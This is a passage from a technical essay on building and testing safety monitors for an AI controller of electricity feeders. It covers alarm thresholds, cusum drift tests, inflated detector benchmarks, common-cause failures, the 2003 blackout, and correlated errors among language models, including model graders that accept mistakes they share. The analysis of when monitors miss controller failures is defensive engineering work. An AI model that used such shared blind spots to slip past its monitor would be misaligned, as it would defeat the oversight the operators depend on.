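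An average also hides bursts of alarms. Neighbouring feeders have the same weather, so a heatwave could set off hundreds of alarms in one afternoon. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms. The monitor should combine alarms that have the same cause, for example by sending one alert that demand is above the training range on 400 feeders.

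Rare problems are also easy to overlook. In laboratory experiments, people searching images for a target tend to miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one.

For alarms that need a person, it makes sense to base the threshold on how much time operators have. A utility could set a budget for its operators' attention, as Marot and colleagues' competition did, by deciding how many alarms its staff can investigate properly and choosing the threshold that produces about that number. At seven alarms a day, the table gives a detection rate of 76%, so the utility would need another way to catch the other 24%.

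One option is to keep the lower threshold and run a second automatic check before calling anyone, such as a simulation of the feeder's next few hours. Suppose the second check dismisses 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones. The operator would then see about three false alarms a day, and 23% of alarms would be real. Detection would fall from 95% to 86%, which is still better than the 76% from a stricter threshold. This calculation assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's.

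### A running total for slow drift

A threshold on each day's score is a poor way to detect gradual ageing, because a small shift seldom pushes any single day over the limit. The cumulative-sum test, or cusum, adds up small deviations instead:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is the day's average residual, measured in standard deviations from its normal value, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total *S* starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and daily values of 1.3, 0.4, 1.9 and 0.8, *S* becomes 0.8, 0.7, 2.1 and 2.4. On a healthy feeder, *z* averages zero, so subtracting *k* each day tends to bring the total back to zero. A second total with the sign of *z* reversed detects drift in the other direction.

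In the earlier ageing example, the residual shifted by 0.001 p.u. and hourly readings had a standard deviation of 0.005. If the hourly errors are independent, a daily average has a standard deviation of

0.005 / √24 ≈ 0.001 p.u.

The shift is therefore about one standard deviation of the daily average. It raises *S* by about 0.5 a day, so *S* should reach a limit of 5 in about ten days.

JMP, a statistics software maker, publishes average times for this test with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, and for a Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from normal.

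| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Days to an alarm, single-value limit | Days to an alarm, cusum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

The cusum detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as a single-value limit and raises fewer false alarms. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that the best value for the cusum's parameter *k* is half the shift the engineer wants to detect. A cusum with a small *k* suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones, so the monitor should keep a single-value limit as well.

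Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. A standard approximation for the average number of days until one total reaches *h* is

*L* ≈ (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the shift minus *k*, and *b* = *h* + 1.166. With no shift, *L* must be halved, because either total can raise a false alarm. For *h* = 5, the formula gives 469 days between false alarms and 10.3 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation, very close to the published 465 and 10.4. It also gives estimates for other limits:

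| *h* | Days between false alarms on one feeder | False alarms a day across 1,000 feeders | Days to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 169 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 469 | 2.1 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 1,286 | 0.8 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 9,556 | 0.1 | 16.3 |

Each extra unit of *h* delays detection by two days but cuts the false alarm rate by almost two thirds. Corrosion and ageing take months to cause harm, so a utility with 1,000 feeders could reasonably choose *h* = 8 and expect about one false alarm every ten days.

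These figures assume that the engineers know the normal average exactly. If their estimate is wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation, the test treats the error as drift, and the time between false alarms falls from 465 days to 139. The figures also assume that each day's residual does not depend on the previous day's. A week of unusual weather can push the total up without any fault, so the utility should check the chosen *h* against the feeder's records.

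After a repair, the monitor can start the total at *h*/2 instead of zero, in case the repair did not work. SigmaXL, another software vendor, calculates that with *h* = 5 this shortens the time to detection from 10.4 to 6.4 days and the time between false alarms from 465 to 430 days.

### Test scores that flatter a detector

Choosing a good threshold depends on reliable tests, but many published scores for detectors that work on time series (sequences of readings) are misleadingly high, often because researchers use a procedure called point adjustment. If a detector raises an alarm at any moment during an anomaly, they count every moment of that anomaly as detected, reasoning that one alarm is enough to make someone act.

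*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which point adjustment raises *F*₁ from 0.32 to 0.85 with no change to the detector.

Point adjustment can even make random alarms look accurate. Suppose a monitor checks the feeder every minute and raises an alarm on a random 1% of readings. A fault that lasts eight hours covers 480 readings, so the chance of at least one alarm during the fault is

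1 − 0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 99%

If 5% of all readings belong to such faults, the random monitor gets an *F*₁ of 0.91 with point adjustment and 0.02 without it.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect on five widely used datasets. It compared random scores with seven published methods, choosing the threshold that gave each method its best result. The table lists the highest *F*₁ among the seven methods on each dataset.

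| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best method, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best method, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment testbed | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
| Water distribution testbed | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| NASA spacecraft (MSL) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| NASA spacecraft (SMAP) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| Computer servers | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

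With point adjustment, random scores beat every trained method on four of the five datasets. The exception was the server data, where anomalies were short, so random alarms were less likely to fall within one.

Kim and colleagues also tried two baselines, an untrained neural network and a score based only on the size of the readings. Without point adjustment, one of the seven methods beat both baselines on four datasets, and none of the other six did so on more than one. A utility should run baselines like these on its own data before paying for a complicated detector.

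Kim and colleagues propose giving credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a rule better suited to a monitor that must act quickly, which counts an anomaly as detected only if the alarm comes within a set number of steps after the anomaly starts. In the earlier example of a rapidly rising voltage, the monitor had one minute to detect the problem, so an alarm seven hours into the fault should count as a miss.

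### What newer benchmarks changed

Liu and Paparrizos tried to correct these problems with TSB-AD, a collection of 1,070 time series from 40 datasets. They removed series with inconsistent labels or unrealistically common anomalies, and set aside data for tuning each detector. Their main measure, VUS-PR, summarises precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of anomalies detected) over all thresholds, with some tolerance around the start and end of each anomaly.

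Simple methods did well. On single series of readings, a version of PCA ranked first among 40 algorithms. On several related series, PCA and a fairly simple neural network both ranked in the top three. The scores are much lower than the older ones. *LEAP* (2026), a summary of published results for related series, reports a VUS-PR of 0.41 out of 1 for the best forecasting network and 0.48 for the best method that compares new readings with stored normal examples.

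A detector's best score also depends on how many attempts it gets. In the single-author preprint *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) ran random detectors on 250 series and counted how often they reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors. With a single attempt, they rarely did so on any of the newer measures. With the best of 41 attempts, they did so on only 8% of series for VUS-PR, but on 60% for AUROC and 98% for affiliation *F*₁, which rewards alarms close to an anomaly.

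Lyu explains that each series contained only one anomaly, so a random detector's AUROC varied widely, and the best of many attempts could look excellent by luck. Luck inflates precision less, because random alarms are right only about as often as anomalies occur. Someone judging a vendor's detector should therefore ask for a precision-based measure and ask how many versions the vendor tried before reporting the best one.

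Even a careful benchmark can overstate a detector's precision on a real feeder. About 5% of the readings in TSB-AD's evaluation sets are anomalous, compared with one day in 1,000 in the earlier example. If a detector caught 95% of anomalies and flagged 5.8% of normal cases, 46% of its alarms would be real at the benchmark's anomaly rate, but only 1.6% would be real at the feeders' rate.

### Injected faults and real ones

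Faults that researchers inject into normal data are usually easier to detect than real ones. In Kim and colleagues' table, the best unadjusted scores were between 0.53 and 0.81 on the water and server data, where the anomalies were injected, and 0.22 and 0.33 on the spacecraft data, where the anomalies came from NASA's incident reports. The comparison is imperfect because the spacecraft training data also contained unlabelled anomalies, but a utility's own records would probably contain some too.

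Engineers who inject a fault know when it starts and tend to make it large enough to matter. They may also tune the threshold to the same kind of fault. Gillioz and colleagues kept the tuning data separate from the final test, but this does not solve the problem if both sets contain the same large anomalies.

On the example feeder, engineers should inject each fault at several sizes and report the smallest size that the monitor reliably detects. For a voltage meter, they could add errors of 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 p.u., some sudden and some growing over a month. They should also keep at least one kind of fault secret from whoever sets the threshold.

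The number of test cases limits what a good result can establish. If a monitor catches all of ten faults, engineers can be 95% confident only that its true detection rate is above 74%. To show a detection rate above 95% with the same confidence, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. The faults also have to be independent, because repeating the same stuck-meter fault 59 times is closer to running a single test.

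### From recorded data to silent running

Trials should begin where a mistake costs nothing and move closer to the real feeder step by step.

To test the monitor on replayed data, engineers run it on a year or more of the feeder's records, in the order the readings arrived and without access to later values. This gives the first realistic false-alarm rate and reveals practical problems such as missing timestamps. The main weakness is that the recorded readings don't change in response to the controller's actions. If engineers add a false voltage reading, the controller may order a different battery setting, but the recorded voltages will still reflect the old one.

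**Simulation.** In a simulator, the controller's actions affect the simulated feeder, so engineers can follow a fault from the first false reading to the voltage it causes. They can also test dangerous faults and let the fallback controller take over. But the simulator may share incorrect records or simplifications with the one used to train the controller, so engineers should vary the line properties, phase labels and customer behaviour in the tests.

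**Hardware in the loop.** Next, engineers connect the actual monitoring computer, communications equipment and device controllers to a real-time simulator, so that the equipment behaves as if it were attached to a feeder. The engineers can unplug a cable, delay messages, restart the monitor during an alarm, or set a clock wrong. The handover example allowed 1.5 minutes for detection and switching while the voltage rose by 0.005 p.u. a minute. If the real equipment takes 20 seconds longer, the voltage rises by another 0.0017 p.u., so the alarm has to come at 1.0408 p.u. instead of 1.0425.

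The final test is silent running, in which the monitor receives live data beside the working controller and records its alarms, but cannot block a command or hand over control. Staff investigate the alarms without time pressure and count how many were real. The trial should last at least a year, because a threshold that works in spring may fail on the hottest day of summer. The monitor provides no protection during the trial, so the simple physical checks must already be active, and the utility may want an operator to approve unusual commands.

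Silent running is good for measuring false alarms but poor for measuring misses. If one day in 1,000 is harmful, a single feeder has about a one-in-three chance of having any harmful day in a year. A year-long trial on 1,000 feeders would include about 365 harmful days, but staff would not find the missed ones by reviewing alarms. Checking a random sample of days without an alarm would hardly help, since at 95% detection only about one in 19,000 of them would be harmful. Staff can find misses more efficiently by starting from evidence of harm, such as voltage violations, blown fuses and customer complaints, and then checking whether the monitor raised an alarm beforehand.

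When the monitor goes live, the utility can begin with warnings only, then allow automatic handovers on a few feeders. Each handover changes what happens next, and the utility cannot test that effect while the monitor runs silently.

### Signs that a threshold is out of date

A threshold that passed every trial can later become wrong even if the monitor hasn't changed. The clearest sign of this is a change in the number of alarms. If 58 alarms are expected a day and feeders raise them independently, the daily count will usually fall between 43 and 73. Weather widens that range, so the utility should compare the count with the same season in earlier years. If the count stays at 100 a day through several ordinary weeks, something has changed and the threshold may no longer be right.

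Too few alarms are as suspicious as too many. At a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, a feeder has a 17% chance of going a month without a false alarm but only a 0.5% chance of going three months without one. A long silence may mean that a data feed has frozen or that someone has disabled the alarm.

Scores can also drift before the alarm count changes noticeably. If the typical score on ordinary days has risen from 1.0 to 1.3 while the threshold is still 2.0, the margin has shrunk by 30%. The utility can detect this by applying a cusum to the scores themselves. Another sign is that operators close alarms within seconds when they used to spend 20 minutes on each, which probably means they have stopped believing them. Even one harmful day that scored well below the threshold deserves an investigation.

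Some changes require a new threshold even if none of these signs has appeared. They include replacing the meters, reconnecting part of the feeder to another substation and, as with Zhang's ensembles, installing a retrained controller. After any such change, engineers should replay recent data through the monitor and repeat the silent trial. In the meantime, they should suspend automatic handovers or base them on the simpler checks.

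When alarms increase, engineers should find the cause before changing the threshold. If the software automatically reset the threshold every month to keep the number of alarms constant, and alarms doubled because a transformer was failing, it would raise the threshold until the warnings stopped. Engineers should test any new threshold on the original fault cases as well as on recent data.

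## How the monitor and the controller can fail together

A monitor's miss rate in a test is an average over the faults that engineers chose to include. The conditional miss rate, which counts only cases in which the AI controller has failed, can be several times higher if whatever causes the controller to fail also impairs the monitor.

### What a shared cause does to the miss rate

Suppose again that a utility has 1,000 feeders and that one feeder-day in 1,000 is harmful, this time always because the controller has failed. The utility then has about one controller failure a day. If the monitor misses 5% of these failures, it misses one every 20 days on average.

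Now suppose that a fifth of the failures have a cause that also affects the monitor, such as a faulty meter that both systems read. The monitor misses half of these failures and still misses 5% of the others. Its conditional miss rate is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14

and one harmful day gets through about every seven days. The shared cause is behind a fifth of the controller's failures but about 70% of the misses. A better detector for ordinary failures would hardly help, since halving the 5% would lower the overall rate only to 12%.

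Engineers can easily overlook this in testing. If they corrupt only the controller's commands, the monitor's inputs stay correct and they will measure a miss rate of 5%. To measure the 50% rate, they have to put the fault in data that both the controller and the monitor read.

The conditional miss rate also depends on which controller is being monitored. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a better controller may fail less often but in ways that the monitor handles badly. They therefore call it an illusory solution to measure the monitor's miss rate once and multiply it by a new measurement of the controller's failure rate whenever the vendor retrains the controller.

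Researchers looked for this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate monitor looked for obstacles with a laser scanner and could brake. The researchers saved the network at several stages of training and ran each version through the same scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the runs with the monitor, and enabled its emergency braking in the last two seconds before a crash. Improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. In some cases, further training could make the controller safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe.

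The same thing could happen on the feeders. Suppose a retrained controller fails only once every two days instead of once a day, but the monitor's conditional miss rate rises from 5% to 14%. The monitor would then miss one harmful day every 14 days instead of every 20. Terrosi and colleagues worked with a partly trained network and a primitive simulated vehicle, so their study shows that the effect can occur but gives little idea of how common it is.

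### Why separate systems fail on the same days

Two systems can fail together even if they share no equipment and neither affects the other. Let *A* be the chance that the controller fails in a given set of conditions, and *B* the chance that the monitor would stay silent if it did. If the two fail independently in any one set of conditions, the chance of a joint failure there is *A* × *B*. Averaged over all the conditions that the feeder meets, it is

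P(both fail) = E[*A*] E[*B*] + Cov(*A*, *B*)

where E is the average and Cov the covariance. The covariance is positive if the conditions that are hard for the controller tend to be hard for the monitor as well.

The next table applies the formula to the 1,000 feeders, assuming that 1% of feeder-days are difficult for both systems, for example because of unusual weather.

| Kind of day | Share of days | Controller fails | Monitor would miss it | Contribution to joint failures |
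|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.081% | 5% | 0.004% |
| Difficult | 1% | 2% | 50% | 0.010% |
| All days | 100% | 0.100% | 5.45% | 0.014% |

Joint failures occur on 0.014% of feeder-days, or one every seven days across the utility. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0055%, or one every 18 days, because it omits the covariance, which adds 0.0085 percentage points. The monitor's average miss rate is 5.45%, but its miss rate when the controller fails is again 14%.

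A controller failure is evidence that the day was difficult, because difficult days are 1% of all days but 20% of the days on which the controller fails. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) makes the same point about two ways of finding faults in a program. Even if the two methods miss any particular fault independently, a randomly chosen fault that one method has missed is probably hard to find, so the other method is more likely to miss it too.

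The mathematics comes from research on redundant software. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyses programs that separate teams develop in the same way. Any given input is then equally difficult for every team, so *A* and *B* are the same function and the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty. Because a variance cannot be negative, joint failures are at least as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, and more common unless all inputs are equally difficult.

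Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the analysis to teams that use different methods. The covariance can then be negative, which makes joint failures rarer than under independence. In the extreme case, two imperfect systems never fail together, because at least one of them works in every situation. Littlewood and colleagues concede that a negative covariance may be unlikely in practice for two versions of a program. But according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, identical development remains the worst case even if the covariance is positive, so using different methods still has some value.

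On the example feeder, the controller may perform poorly on a sunny public holiday because its training data included none. A check based on the network equations works the same way on holidays as on other days, so the holiday should add little to the covariance. It would add much more if the monitor were a detector trained on the same sunny weekdays and cloudy holidays as the controller.

The formula also gives the benefit of adding a second monitor of the same kind. Suppose each of two monitors misses 5% of ordinary failures and half of those on difficult days. If the utility knew only the 5%, it might expect both to miss a failure 0.25% of the time, or once every 400 days. The actual rate is

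0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.50² = 0.052

or about once every 19 days. This is better than the 14% of a single monitor, but far from what the utility thought it was buying.

These rates count every failure equally, although some do far more harm than others. A monitor that catches 19 excessive tap movements but misses one overloaded transformer has a miss rate of 5%, the same as if it had caught the overload and missed one of the tap movements. Littlewood and colleagues note that a method that finds many small faults can be inefficient at finding large ones, and may do little to improve reliability.

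### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming rather than from work on grids or AI. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) gives the example of a safety system that works as long as at least one of its three programs does. If each program failed on one demand in 100, and the failures were independent, the system would fail on only one demand in a million.

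Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat, and each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

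Six of the programs never failed, and the worst still got 99% of the cases right. But 1,255 of the million cases made more than one program fail, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. Two of those cases made eight programs fail.

Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one group of students copying each other or attending the same lectures. Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, and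 the answers were surprisingly similar.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which the two researchers published a few years later, reports that the average failure rate fell from 700 per million cases for one program to 40 per million for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one per million.

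The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment had tested classroom programmers using a casual process, on a problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in six languages. The developers in that study removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

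Knight and Leveson object that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested whether its programs failed independently. The study's 64-page specification also dictated algorithms and data structures, so the programmers had less freedom to write different programs. Knight and Leveson also note that their own programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

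They were defending their own work but had independent support. A NASA-led group collected the same kind of data from 20 programs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and, according to the reply, came to the same conclusion. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to that group, so it is hard to argue that its method was biased against the critics.

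Separate development cannot establish independence for a grid monitor either, but the tenfold excess does not carry over. The 27 programs all did the same job, while a monitor does a different job from the controller and can use a different method, so their failures could overlap much less. They could also overlap more, because a monitor and controller may share faulty meters or training data, which the students' programs did not.

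Operating experience will also be slow to show whether the controller and monitor fail independently. If the controller failed on one day in 1,000 and the monitor independently missed 5% of those failures, a single feeder would have a joint failure about once in 55 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the far stricter targets of life-critical systems such as aircraft controls, no experiment could justify assuming independence.

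### What the two systems may share

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. Engineers must find and remove common causes of failure and cascading failures, in which one system brings down the other. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, because the monitor takes over its safety requirement. If the two systems are not actually independent, neither meets that requirement.

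Shared sensors are the most obvious problem. The monitor in the earlier example could detect a stuck meter only because it used the neighbouring meters. If it had taken the voltage from the stuck meter, it would have found no residual.

A clock shared by the monitor and the controller can hide a fault from both. Suppose a substation computer collects all the readings and also supplies the time to both systems. If it stalls at 2 p.m., the readings and the clock stop together. Every reading then appears to be only a few seconds old, so the check for stale data passes, and the controller keeps using the 2 p.m. sunshine and demand readings into the evening. A check for values that stay the same too long would also miss the fault if it relied on the stopped clock.

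The two systems may also have learned from the same training data or simulator, as Zhang's critics and controller did. This can happen even when the models are built separately. Suppose a 1.2 MW solar park joined the feeder last year and is missing from the simulator that both developers used. If each megawatt raises the nearby voltage by 0.02 p.u., the true voltage at noon is 0.024 p.u. higher than either model predicts. The controller chooses settings that should give 1.035 p.u., the monitor predicts the same value, and the voltage reaches 1.059 p.u. The command would pass the monitor's check, and a meter beside the solar park would reveal the error only afterwards.

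Models of the same family can make the same mistake even if their training data differ. The outputs of some neural networks level off outside the range on which they were trained. Suppose the controller and the monitor both use such networks, and both were trained on demand of up to 10 MW, at which the voltage at the end of the feeder is 0.955 p.u. In a heatwave, demand reaches 11.5 MW, and the voltage falls by 0.008 p.u. for each extra megawatt, to 0.943 p.u. If both networks still predict about 0.955 p.u., the controller does not discharge the batteries and the monitor raises no alarm. Salako and Strigini describe a human version of this, in which separate organisations have the same blind spots because their staff went to similar schools and used similar reference books.

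A monitor and a controller bought from one supplier share code and updates. Suppose both use the same software library to read and write battery commands, and an update reverses the library's sign convention, so that positive numbers mean charging instead of discharging. When the controller commands a battery to discharge at 0.5 MW in the evening, the battery charges at 0.5 MW instead. The monitor reads the command through the same library, so it interprets the command as a sensible order to discharge. If the supplier installs the update on all 1,000 feeders overnight, they will all fail in the same way the next evening.

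Shared power supplies and communications are at least as likely to fail. If the monitor sends its handover order over the same radio link as the controller's commands, a storm that cuts the link leaves every battery at its last setting and prevents the monitor from handing over control. Storms also damage lines and solar panels, which creates the unfamiliar conditions in which the controller most needs replacing. Xie notes more generally that one weakness, such as delayed measurements, may simultaneously affect an AI model's reliability and the physical stability of the grid.

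The monitor can also lose its independence gradually if the utility keeps retraining it on behaviour that the controller has made normal. Suppose the controller's behaviour changes over its first year in service, so that the tap changer's daily movements rise steadily from four to 24, or by about 1.7 a month. If the daily count has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the monitor raises an alarm at three standard deviations, the alarm threshold is 4.5 movements above the average. A monitor that updates its average every month will rarely raise an alarm, because each month's increase is well below 4.5. A monitor that kept the original average of four would raise one on a typical day in the third month, when the count passes 8.5.

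Deliberate tampering is a common cause too, since one manipulated input may mislead both the controller and the monitor.

Sharing information can still help. If the utility finds that its records list a customer on the wrong phase, it should tell both developers. Salako and Strigini discuss the same trade-off for corrections to a software specification. A correction makes each system less likely to fail, but if it contains an error, it can introduce that error into both. Sharing corrections can therefore make joint failures more or less likely, so complete isolation is not necessarily best.

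### The blackout of August 2003

Monitoring tools failed during a grid emergency on 14 August 2003, although no AI was involved. The resulting blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. In its 2004 final report, the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the blackout's start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

| Time | Power grid | Monitoring |
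|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | The regional coordinator's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A large generator near Cleveland trips | |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 14:41 | | The main server for the alarms fails |
| 14:54 | | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A first high-voltage line touches a tree and trips | |
| 15:32 | A second line trips in the same way | |
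| 15:41 | A third line trips in the same way | |
| 16:04 | | The state estimator returns to full automatic operation |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line trips and the cascade begins | |

FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had stopped, and for more than an hour they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. The company's computer staff knew that the servers had failed and were trying to restart them, but did not tell the operators what this meant for the alarms. When neighbouring operators phoned to report signs of trouble, FirstEnergy's operators gave the calls too little weight because their own screens showed no alarms.

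The loss of the backup server is a clear example of common-cause failure. When the main server failed, the system moved its programs to the backup, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The backup protected the utility against a hardware failure, but the fault was in the software, which both servers ran.

The state estimator belonged to MISO, the organisation responsible for monitoring the wider region. When a line in Indiana tripped, the software's model of the network still showed it in service, so the measurements no longer fitted the equations. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix the problem, then forgot to switch them on again. After someone noticed, another line outage missing from the model stopped the software from finding a solution. Neither line was among those that set off the cascade, but the mechanism is important for a grid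 monitor because line outages weaken the grid and, if the model does not register them, also disable the tool that should assess the damage.

The alarm software failure and the lines' contact with trees did not cause each other, and nothing in the task force's findings traces them to one cause. The case is therefore evidence of how much harm can follow when a monitor stops raising alarms, but weaker evidence of how often a monitor and the system it watches fail for the same reason. The task force estimated that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of customer load around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have prevented the cascade. Operators had no reason to consider this because they believed their grid was healthy.

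### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made code cheap to produce, which has revived interest in redundant programs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says the main objection was cost, since *N* independent versions cost about *N* times as much as one, and reports that people are now experimenting with many versions of the same program. A utility might ask one language model to write or operate the controller and another to check it. How much protection this gives depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

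*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It compared every pair of models in two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |

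After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often on HuggingFace and 2 points more often on Helm. On HuggingFace, a shared base architecture added another 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim, Garg and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a different measure of similarity.

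A different supplier is weak evidence of a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

In the experiment closest to monitoring, one model graded the other models' answers. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. It often inflated the scores of models from its own company especially.

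Suppose a language model on the example feeder picks one of four battery schedules, and a second model checks it by choosing independently and raising an alarm if they differ. If the second model is wrong on half of the cases where the first is wrong, and they agree on 60% of those, the check misses

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

of the first model's mistakes. With random wrong answers, it would miss 17%.

The baseline of random wrong answers makes the correlation look somewhat worse than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as for models. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two accurate models that both gave the correct answer would count as having made the same mistake. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. The study covers only models from before mid-2025. If the trend with accuracy has continued,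 today's stronger models would be more alike, but these data cannot confirm that.

The results apply fairly directly to a language model that approves another language model's requests, but much less to the kind of controller that sets the example feeder's 21 pieces of equipment. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, while a feeder controller learns from one network's records or simulator. A feeder controller also chooses numbers, so two models can be wrong in the same direction by different amounts. The 60% figure therefore can't be used to estimate a grid model's conditional miss rate. The influence of a shared supplier or architecture is more likely to carry over, and grid models from different suppliers could still have learned from the same simulator.

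Tests of monitors in aviation give a more encouraging result. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined three kinds of monitor for a vision system that helps aircraft land. One checked whether conditions were within the system's design limits, another looked for unfamiliar images, and the third tried to detect when the model was likely to be wrong. Together they improved safety by nearly the sum of their separate gains, so each must have caught mostly hazards that the others missed. The system also rejected more images as the researchers added monitors, which made it available less often. The comparison measures only the overlap between monitors. Monitors that complement one another could still share a camera with the model they watch, and a camera fault could then affect them all.

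## Measuring and reducing shared failures

A utility can estimate the conditional miss rate before it lets an AI controller run a real feeder. Engineers list everything the controller and monitor both depend on, disturb each item in a simulator, and count the monitor's misses only in the runs where the controller failed.

### Listing what both systems depend on

Engineers first trace each input of the monitor and the controller back to its source. Some monitors share all their inputs with the controller by design. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it watches and predicts how risky that component's output is. On the example feeder, such a monitor would depend on every meter, forecast and record that the controller uses.

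Other shared items are harder to find. Forecasts from two companies may come from the same weather model. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, describes several emergency valves that closed too slowly during a fire. The valves shared a hydraulic power unit that a crew had recently overhauled, and air had probably remained in the lines. Inspecting the valves one at a time would not have revealed the connection.

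CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep an inventory of their AI components and everything that relies on them. They also recommend asking each vendor for a software bill of materials, which lists the software inside a product. If the controller and the monitor come from different vendors, comparing their lists is a quick way to find shared libraries.

| Shared item | Disturbance to try in the simulator |
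|---|---|
| Voltage meters | Freeze a reading, or shift it by 0.01 p.u. |
| Clock | Stop it, or set it an hour wrong |
| Network records | Move a customer to another phase on the simulated feeder but not in the records |
| Forecasts | Give both systems yesterday's forecast |
| Training data or simulator | Add equipment that neither developer modelled |
| Software library | Reverse a sign or change a unit |
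| Radio link or power supply | Cut it just before a handover |
| Maintenance staff | Give every meter the same calibration error |

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* recommends a failure mode and effect analysis, in which engineers ask how each item can fail and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. This also helps find cascading failures. For example, a monitor that fills the network with log messages could delay the readings the controller relies on.

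### Disturbing the shared items

The simulated feeder must be able to differ from the one the developers assumed. In the earlier example, both developers used a simulator that lacked a 1.2 MW solar park. The controller and the monitor will both pass a test run in that simulator. If engineers add the solar park and leave both systems unchanged, the voltage will reach 1.059 p.u. before the monitor raises an alarm.

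Xie found that safety tests of grid AI often use small datasets or idealised simulations, with too little attention to communication delays, sensor faults, tampering, rare events and changes in the network's layout. All of these can affect a monitor as well as a controller, so tests that omit them will tend to underestimate the conditional miss rate.

The test also needs to define controller failure using the true voltages in the simulator. Suppose a meter is stuck at 0.97 p.u. while the true voltage rises to 1.06. If engineers judged the run by the meter reading, they would record that the controller succeeded and that the monitor was right not to raise an alarm.

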